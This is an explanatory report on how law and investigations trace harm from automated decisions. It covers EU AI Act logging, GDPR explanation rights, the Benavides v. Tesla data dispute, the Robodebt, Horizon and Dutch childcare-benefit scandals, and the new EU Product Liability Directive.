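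Keeping everything forever causes problems too. Logs of loan decisions are full of sensitive details that thieves could steal, and the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. But it allows them to refuse to erase data they need for legal claims. The lender could also keep old software versions, settings and screen designs indefinitely, because these contain little or nothing about applicants.

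The baker can improve her position by complaining early and in writing. In American courts, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it on a schedule. If it fails to, a judge may penalise it or presume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case. This would not have helped her in Germany in March 2029, because nobody had a reason to expect a claim when the developer deleted the logs.

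### What the logs leave out

A log kept for ten years is of little use if it doesn't record the reviewer's work. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum log contents only for remote identification systems whose matches two people must usually confirm, and those logs must identify the two people. For credit scoring, the article requires only a record of events that help to spot risks, follow up on the system after its sale and monitor how it runs. The lender could log every score and still be unable to show whether its reviewer opened a bank statement.

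*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check. It proposes also logging "interaction traces", which would record when authority passes from the software to a person, the software's intended and actual roles, where a person checked the work, and who made the final decision. Article 12's wording does not clearly require this much, but these records would help the baker by showing whether the reviewer was deciding or merely passing on a decision.

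Engineers are also writing standards for these logs. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, and who may see it. The draft, published in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes human interventions and audits among the triggers. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and logging costs money and can slow the system down.

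*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard on logging had reached its final draft by June 2026. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, had just gone out for comment, and neither was finished. The German standards body, DIN, now lists the international standard with a 2026 date but still treats the German version as a project based on a final draft (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Companies preparing for December 2027 can therefore read a nearly settled text on logging in general, but the European text meant to connect it to the AI Act is less advanced.

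Ordinary disorganisation may destroy more evidence than any gap in the standards. Abhishek Sharma, a consultant, has checked about a dozen organisations' readiness for the Act. He reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies had a policy on how long to keep records, but often could not show that it covered the AI system in question or that anybody knew how to retrieve the logs. When asked about human oversight, teams would point to an organisation chart. Sharma sells this kind of advice and saw only a few companies, but his account is plausible.

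### The lender may not be able to explain its own decision

When the baker asks the lender what happened, the lender may not know. Piernot and Jankov argue that EU law now identifies more clearly which organisation must answer for an automated decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs. Each company that contributed to the decision may hold part of the record, and some parts may belong to nobody in particular.

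In the lending case, the credit agency knows how it matched the default to the baker, the developer knows how the software turned the default into a lower score, and the lender knows its cut-off and its reviewer's targets. If the lender's contract with the developer does not guarantee access to old versions of the software and its logs, the lender may have to ask for them as a favour, and the developer has little reason to help prove that its own product was at fault. The lender could have demanded access before it signed, although a small lender buying from a large supplier may not have had much choice.

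The Court of Justice dealt with one part of this problem in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and CK wanted to know how it had led to a refusal. The agency resisted giving details, citing trade secrets.

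According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that CK was entitled to an explanation clear enough to understand and challenge the decision. A passage quoted by datenschutz-notizen requires the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

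One sentence of that kind would be enough for the baker to know at once that something was wrong. It would say that the recent default took 69 points off her score and that she would have passed without it. The word "actually" should also matter to a company that has lost its records, since such a company may be able to describe how its current software works but not what it applied to her in January.

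But the ruling concerns automated decisions, so the lender could again cite its reviewer to argue that it doesn't apply. The baker could still use the GDPR's general right to a copy of her data, which would include the default. In an earlier case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the same court held in 2023 that people can also learn when and why a company's staff looked at their data, though usually not who did. She could try to use this to find out whether anyone had opened her bank statements.

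None of these rights gives her access to other people's complaints, the manager's targets or the developer's test results. Those records would prove carelessness, and she will usually have to go to court to get them.

### Trade secrets and court orders

Courts in England and the United States can make each side in a lawsuit hand over relevant documents, including those that damage its own case, and can often order outsiders such as the system's developer to do the same. German courts order much less and usually expect a claimant to identify the document she wants, so she can hardly ask for test results if she doesn't know the test was run.

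Companies often object that the documents contain trade secrets. The objection can be genuine, because a competitor could copy a scoring method and applicants could learn to game it. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that, under the EU court's ruling in the Austrian case, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The EU court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

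Colorado's bill as introduced was more favorable to companies. A deployer could leave trade secrets out of its disclosures as long as it told the person that it was withholding something. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the person would know that information was missing but could not use the act to have a judge examine that information.

In a lawsuit, judges can protect secrets without hiding the evidence. For example, they can let only the lawyers and an independent expert see the software, or forbid anyone to use the documents outside the case. This works well in large cases, but the baker lost about 750 euros in extra interest, and an expert who charged 200 euros an hour would use that up in less than four hours.

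Even a court order does not always produce the evidence. According to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, the family of a 19-year-old woman who died in a crash told a Florida state court that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests on impacts to the underside of its cars, and asked for sanctions that would end the case. This is the family's account, but it illustrates how long a claimant can spend arguing over access to test results before anyone discusses what they show.

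### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known recent dispute over such evidence also involved Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

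McGee's part was easy to prove, since he admitted looking for the phone. To show that Tesla was also at fault, Angulo and the Benavides family wanted to know what the car had detected and how Autopilot had responded. They asked for the video and sensor data the car had recorded just before the crash, but Tesla said it did not have the data.

The plaintiffs still had access to the car's Autopilot computer. As The Washington Post reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (2025), they hired a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip. Their experts also found traces showing that the car had sent crash data to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later acknowledged that it had the data on its servers. Its lawyer called the company's handling clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything on purpose.

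Tesla's explanation may be true, since a large company can lose track of a file and Tesla argued that the data helped its case. But the plaintiffs could not have tested Tesla's original answer if someone had scrapped the car or wiped the chip. The baker has no equivalent of that chip, because the lender and its suppliers processed her application entirely on their own computers.

At the trial, Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award was $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the verdict, since jurors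 do not give reasons.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Its latest entry is from 9 July 2026, when the Chamber and other business groups filed a brief arguing that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

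Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, also supported Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or, if it upholds Tesla's liability, to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

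## How have past investigations traced harm to people and organisations?

Benavides's family found their evidence on a single chip. In three larger scandals, in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, automated systems harmed thousands of people, and the evidence was scattered across government departments, a supplier's error logs and lawyers' memos. It took six to twenty years to come out. Two of the systems were ordinary rule-based software, and the third was a fairly simple statistical model.

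### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments it said it had overpaid. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the government wrote to ask for an explanation, and it raised a debt against anyone who couldn't disprove the figure.

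Suppose a student earns 1,300 Australian dollars a fortnight for 12 fortnights of the year, then studies and claims benefits for the other 14. She correctly reports no income while studying. The software averages her yearly pay of A$15,600 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$600 for each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she seems to have received A$250 too much in each of the 14 fortnights. The software therefore calculates a debt of A$3,500, although she owes nothing.

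Income averaging is accurate only for people whose pay never changes, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, an expert witness on the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

The government had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. A mismatch was a reason for an officer to investigate, and officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. The plan for Robodebt assumed 866,857 interventions and savings of about a billion dollars. The department could achieve this only if it stopped doing the checking itself and left recipients to find their old payslips, some from as far back as 2010.

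An officer who phoned the student's employer would have found the mistake, but one who merely approved the A$3,500 would have confirmed it, because the software had correctly calculated the sum using a wrong rule. The lesson a lawyer draws from the scandal in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, that "There should have been a human in the loop", is therefore only partly right.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful?

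In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the need to change the law. By March, the version prepared for the cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

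Recipients who appealed were often right. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the software continued to average other recipients' income.

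The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017 after public criticism and concluded that it complied with the law. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it did not comply. By then the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis and collected about A$751 million of it.

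In August 2022, a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel people to testify and hand over documents. It issued 380 formal demands for information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. In its July 2023 report, the commission found that the scheme was flawed from the outset because it ignored the legally required method of calculating income and frequently produced wrong debts. In a separate sealed chapter, the commission referred individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

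### Six names in a sealed chapter

The commission sent six of the names to Australia's new anti-corruption agency, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. An official who oversees the agency then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The agency had the decision reconsidered, began an investigation in April 2025 under a deputy without that conflict, and published the result in March 2026 as *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

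The agency found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, told colleagues at Social Services in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, though he knew averaging was central to it. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four: Morrison, former Human Services head Kathryn Campbell, and the officials Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino.

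The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had found the facts on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The agency can also compel witnesses to answer questions. This power helped it establish what the two had done, but prosecutors could not use the key admissions it obtained.

Morrison's defence was similar to that of the baker's reviewer. The royal commission had asked whether he knew that the cabinet proposal was misleading, or had dishonestly avoided an obvious question about it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected both suggestions. Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals in his budget submission. Ministers on the budget committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and mostly relied on the finance department's summaries rather than studying the attached proposals. Morrison's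 own department had certified that the scheme needed no new law, and the anti-corruption commission thought a competent minister could rely on this.

The finding about one man's honesty is reasonable, but it also means that the cabinet's approval, the highest human check on the scheme, tested very little. Ministers approved what officials had certified, and a colleague had misled some of those officials.

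A separate disciplinary inquiry examined whether public servants had broken their code of conduct, which can happen without dishonesty. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 of the 16 people referred to it had breached the code, 97 times in total. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13. The inquiry did not substantiate the allegation that Campbell had misled the cabinet, but its findings against her included failing to make sure her department obtained legal advice in 2017.

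Neither woman could receive a penalty because both had left their posts. For five years, they must disclose the findings if asked when seeking government work. Parliament had to amend the law that August to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former department heads. Only four of the other ten people were still public servants, and the recommended penalties for them were reprimands, fines and demotions. The commission also noted that junior and front-line staff had raised concerns properly and that their superiors had not listened.

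### The price of the missing documents

The victims' first class action began in November 2019 and ended in a 2021 settlement of about A$112 million. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

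He had not seen many of the documents that the royal commission later obtained, because the government had not disclosed them in the lawsuit. Those documents allowed the victims to allege misfeasance in public office, which required them to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that officials knew of or disregarded the likely harm. Two members of the group sought to reopen the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Beach approved the deal in June 2026.

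Of that sum, A$475 million is for compensation. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of roughly A$3,500 each after the company that funded the case takes its A$35 million. Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or apply for more if they can document their losses, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. If a debt contributed to someone's death, partners and other close relatives who became ill because of the death can also claim. The last payments are due by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

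The same victims, suing over the same software, received more than four times as much once they had the defendant's internal documents. New claimants and the passage of time explain some of the difference, but the judgment leaves little doubt that the documents were the main reason for the second settlement.

### Horizon and the missing money

In Britain, an accounting program called Horizon helped to send innocent people to prison. The state-owned Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. The company that built Horizon later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for money missing from the till. If Horizon calculated that a branch should have £30,000 and the till held £22,000, the Post Office demanded the £8,000 difference from the sub-postmaster.

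Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In 2015, at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. She pressed "enter" several times and Horizon recorded four transfers, which made the branch appear to be £24,000 short.

Auditors visited branches, counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's total, but nobody checked whether that total was correct. Until 2005, sub-postmasters who disputed a shortfall could hold it in a separate account. The Post Office then removed that option, so they had to accept the figure or stop trading.

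Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to the records that might have cleared the defendants.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Her expert had asked for more of Horizon's data but received only part of it. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a note Jenkins had written about a bug that was corrupting the accounts of dozens of branches, but nobody gave it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

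### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made such convictions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law and thought the rule served no useful purpose. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working properly.

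This presumption is sensible for a supermarket till but harsh on someone in Misra's position, because the evidence that would rebut it was in Fujitsu's error logs. She needed the logs to challenge the figures, but nobody would take her request for them seriously until she had challenged the figures convincingly.

Restoring the old rule might not have saved her. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working, so Fujitsu's engineers could easily have vouched for Horizon. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall made a better proposal. Anyone relying on a computer's output should first have to disclose the system's known errors, its security record and how its owner handles faults, which would put the burden on the party that has the documents.

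The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 on reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly. It distinguished records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, which it did not want to make harder to use as evidence. The presumption was still in force at the end of that year.

### How the Post Office lost

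Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster in Wales, began questioning Horizon's figures in 2000 and lost his branch in 2003. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published his story and six others, and he founded a campaign group. Until then, many sub-postmasters had believed they were the only ones with the problem, some because the Post Office's helpline had told them so.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, and that the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. The Post Office soon stopped most of its Horizon prosecutions. But it did not show Clarke's advice to the people already convicted until November 2020.

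Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, which resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors and at first questioned whether it was relevant. The claimants' experts eventually got thousands of entries. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, compared the Post Office's faith in Horizon to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He held that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

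The Post Office had settled days earlier for £57.75 million, but most of that went on legal and funding costs, and the claimants got about £20,000 each. The judgment gave convicted sub-postmasters grounds to appeal. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and held that the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence had made the prosecutions an abuse of the court's process. Most of the other convicted sub-postmasters had still not appealed when a television drama made the scandal famous in January 2024. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute that May.

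A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams started in 2020 and gained powers to compel evidence the next year. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered the harm to people and their compensation, and left blame to a later volume. Williams found that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the company kept insisting that its data were accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

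By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing by the end of the year. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost a state honour. Police opened a criminal investigation in 2020 and had charged nobody by the end of 2025.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove she had paid the last 200 euros of her own share might have to repay the full 10,000. Families with several years of claims ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

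From 2013 the authority used a model trained on earlier applications to score new ones for the risk of error. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why the model had flagged a case. An official in that position has to look for a problem without knowing what it might be, and under the all-or-nothing rule a missing signature could be enough for the applicant to lose the whole benefit.

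People, not the model, made some of the harmful decisions. In the case that exposed the scandal, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and in 2014 stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without assessing each family. Judges were another human check, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the authority was leaving documents out of the files it gave to judges. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. From 2018, the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws kept publishing new evidence, while the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for answers. When parents asked for their own files in 2019, some received pages that officials had blacked out almost completely.

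Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors ignored the memo, and it became public only in October 2020. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath. It reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, for which it also blamed parliament and the courts.

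The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. That month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for such acts. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, won the election in March and formed another government. The privacy regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its discriminatory use of nationality data and another 3.7 million for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. One part of the state paid these fines to another. Parents recognised as victims get at least 30,000 euros, and more than 40,000 parents had qualified by 2025.

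### What made it possible to trace the harm

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | An unlawful rule, applied to everyone | Bugs that created false shortfalls | A harsh rule, and a model that used nationality |
| Human check | Officers' enquiries largely replaced by letters to recipients | Auditors who trusted the software's total | Officials who did not know why a case was flagged |
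| Internal legal warning | 2014 | 2013 | 2017 |
| From first harm to authoritative finding | 8 years | About 20 years | About 6 years |
| Main payer | The state | The state and the state-owned Post Office | The state |
| Individuals | Two corruption findings, 12 people in breach of the conduct code, no prosecutions | One honour lost, nobody charged by the end of 2025 | Ministers resigned, no prosecutions |

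In all three cases, a lawyer working for the organisation had described the problem in writing years before the people harmed could use that document. Investigators therefore needed the power to obtain documents, rather than to work out from scratch what the organisation should have known. This is why so little came out until courts and inquiries could order people to hand documents over. In Australia, an ombudsman who relied mostly on officials' cooperation reached the wrong conclusion.

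Journalists and campaigners could not force anyone to hand over files, but they found other victims, which made it much harder to treat each complaint as one person's mistake, and put pressure on politicians to start inquiries with legal powers. *Computer Weekly* did this for the sub-postmasters a decade before they won in court.

Group litigation let people bring cases that none of them could have afforded alone. A Robodebt claimant with A$3,500 at stake is in much the same position as the baker with her 750 euros of extra interest. But a group can settle before the important documents come out, as the Robodebt claimants did in 2021, or spend most of its money on getting them, as the sub-postmasters did.

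The number of victims also affected whether anyone investigated. Governments set up these inquiries after harm to tens of thousands of voters, or hundreds of wrongful convictions, had made the subject impossible to avoid. If the baker's lender had mixed up the files of forty people, probably nobody would have looked for a memo.

### Why organisations paid and few individuals did

A claim against an organisation needs less proof than a prosecution of an individual. The Australian government could be liable for what its employees did at work without anyone deciding how much each of them had contributed, and the Robodebt claim did not depend on anyone's state of mind for most of its history. To punish Withnell or Wilson, a prosecutor would have had to prove what that person knew and intended during a few specific weeks many years earlier.

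The passage of time also protected individuals more than organisations. Both had retired by the time the anti-corruption agency reported, as had most of the people who would otherwise have faced discipline. A department can still pay after its managers have left. Individuals had a further defence because the work was divided among many people. A minister could rely on officials, officials on another department, and the Post Office's lawyers on Fujitsu's engineer.

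Some of this restraint is justified. Many of those involved were careless, badly informed or under pressure, and it would be unfair to treat them as criminals just because the total harm was so large. But the organisations paid with public money, so taxpayers bore most of the cost, while the officials who had ignored warnings mostly kept their savings and pensions. A manager who watched these cases would conclude that there is little personal risk in ignoring a legal memo.

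The people imprisoned over Horizon were sub-postmasters. They worked most directly with the system and had the least power to examine it, much like the operators in Elish's account of moral crumple zones. The courts quickly attributed shortfalls to individuals when the only evidence they saw came from the software's owner.

### What simple software made easier

These cases are a better guide to how organisations hide mistakes than to how investigators would examine a complex AI system. Robodebt's central fault was dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. A lawyer could see the error without reading any code, and once a court or the government accepted that the rule was unlawful, that conclusion applied to everyone whose debt was based on it. The Dutch model used nationality as an explicit input, so the regulator could find it in a list of inputs.

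The harm from Horizon was harder to trace because its bugs appeared only in certain branches under certain conditions, and experts had to reconstruct them from error logs. But the bugs stayed the same long enough for engineers to describe them. If a model learned to use a combination of postcode and shopping habits as a substitute for nationality, its log would not record this as an error, and a mistake it made about one family might not help investigators understand how it treated the next.

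The memos and emails would be just as useful, though. Most of the evidence against named people in these scandals concerned what they had read, signed, left out or told someone else, and very little came from the software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and set standards for documenting important discussions. Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt's averaging within days. With a large learned model, the record of who approved it, and after which warnings, may be easier to understand than the model itself.

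## How does liability law help people who cannot prove what went wrong?

Courts and inquiries eventually forced the release of documents in the Robodebt, Horizon and Dutch benefits scandals, but no government will set up a royal commission for one patient whose tumour was missed. She has to rely on ordinary liability law, the rules on who must compensate whom. Lawmakers can make her claim easier to prove by removing the need to show carelessness, making the defendant hand over evidence, or telling courts to assume a fact unless the defendant disproves it.

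### Four routes after a missed tumour

Suppose a hospital radiologist checks a chest scan with an AI diagnostic tool that the hospital bought from an outside developer. The tool marks the scan as clear and the radiologist agrees. Fourteen months later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the scan.

The patient would usually start with a negligence claim. She must show that someone who owed her a duty of care failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her harm. In England, a doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same for logically defensible reasons. The radiologist may pass that test if many of his colleagues also trust the tool.

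If the radiologist was careless, the patient can also sue the hospital, because an employer is vicariously liable for its employees' wrongs. Vicarious liability does not cover the tool's errors, because the tool is not a person and cannot commit a wrong.

An organisation with a non-delegable duty remains responsible for it even after hiring someone else to perform it. English hospitals owe their patients such a duty of care, so they cannot easily defend a claim by blaming a supplier.

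Under strict product liability, the manufacturer of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. If a diagnostic tool misses a patient's tumour, she still has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect harmed her. A defect can be hard to prove when the tool makes predictions, because even the best tool might have missed the same tumour.

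### Europe's new rules on defective products

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 rules on defective products covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, settles the question by including software in its definition of a product. It covers software that follows fixed rules as well as AI, and exempts only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules apply to products that first go on sale or into use from 9 December 2026. The old directive still governs earlier products, so whether a hospital installed its tool before or after that date could matter for years.

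The patient can sue the tool's manufacturer and, if that company is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative. If the fault lies in a built-in component, she can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer. This would solve much of the burning-fridge problem that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers raised about English law, because the fridge's owner would not have to sue the foreign maker of an AI chip.

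The manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the radiologist was careless too, though it may later recover some of the money from the hospital. A developer can therefore no longer reduce a victim's compensation by blaming the human who was supposed to catch the mistake. It can still argue that its tool was not defective or that the defect did not cause the harm.

A patient with enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. This is a large change in countries like Germany, where courts order little disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so delivering four million unexplained log entries may not be enough. The manufacturer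 can ask for evidence in return, such as the patient's medical records.

An injured person must normally prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. In five situations, however, the court presumes part of this unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The rebuttals below are hypothetical.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | How the manufacturer might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
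| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The tool was defective | Independent tests show that it was as safe as people could expect |
| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The tool was defective | The breach did not make the tool any less safe |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The tool was defective | The hospital's scanner had sent it corrupted images |
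| The tool was defective, and her injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury | The tumour was already too advanced to treat |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | An expert could have settled the question with the evidence disclosed |

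If a product lacks a legally required ability to log its operation, a court can presume that it is defective. The directive's preamble gives this as an example of a broken safety rule, and it is relevant when evidence is missing. However, the AI Act's own logging rules do not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

The disclosure presumption may not help a patient when the manufacturer no longer has the logs. A manufacturer has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so one that lawfully deleted its logs after six months will argue that it disclosed everything it had to. The patient would then have to use one of the other presumptions.

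The presumption for excessively difficult cases is the one aimed most directly at AI. The preamble mentions claims in which the victim would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. How much the presumption helps depends on how courts interpret "likely". If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in Ireland, where a claimant who shows that much wins anyway, but it would considerably lower the standard of proof in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true.

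### What the presumptions do for 600 patients

When the faulty software update raised wrongful loan refusals from 400 to 600 a month, each wrongly refused applicant had a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by it, which was too low for any of them to win. Suppose the update had instead been to a tumour-detection tool, and missed tumours had risen from 400 to 600 among similar patients. If the patients proved that the update was defective, the court would presume that the defect caused all 600 missed tumours, because a missed tumour is the kind of harm one would expect from it.

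The manufacturer could respond by running the old version on the same scans to identify the 400 tumours it would have missed anyway and the 200 patients whom the update harmed. A manufacturer that had not kept the old version could only point to the monthly totals. If a court accepted those totals as a rebuttal, all 600 patients would lose again. If it did not, the manufacturer would pay for all 600 missed tumours, although the update caused only 200 of the misses. Manufacturers cannot know in advance which view a court will take, so they have good reason to keep their old versions.

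A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Another defence is that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this fails if the defect came from an update, or a missing safety update, that was under the manufacturer's control. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

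### Why the baker cannot use it

The directive compensates people for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for work.

A victim can also claim financial losses that result from such damage, like wages lost through illness. But financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not count on their own. The directive therefore excludes the wrongful refusal of the baker's loan, which cost her about 750 euros in extra interest, and most wrongful decisions about jobs, benefits and insurance.

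Even if the refusal had made the baker clinically depressed, she would have trouble showing a defect. The lender's software correctly scored a wrong record, and, according to the preamble, information is not a product.

She has a better claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which the directive does not affect. She would have to prove that a company broke the regulation, that she suffered a loss and that the breach caused it. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the company must then show it was not at fault. The stray default looks like a breach of the rule that personal data must be accurate. She would not need the manager's targets or the developer's test results to prove that breach, which makes a claim for 750 euros more realistic.

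### National laws and an abandoned directive

A directive must become national law before people can use it against a private company. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to do this, and they may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law as far as possible in line with the directive, but they cannot ignore a national statute that plainly conflicts with it. A victim might then have to sue the state for her loss.

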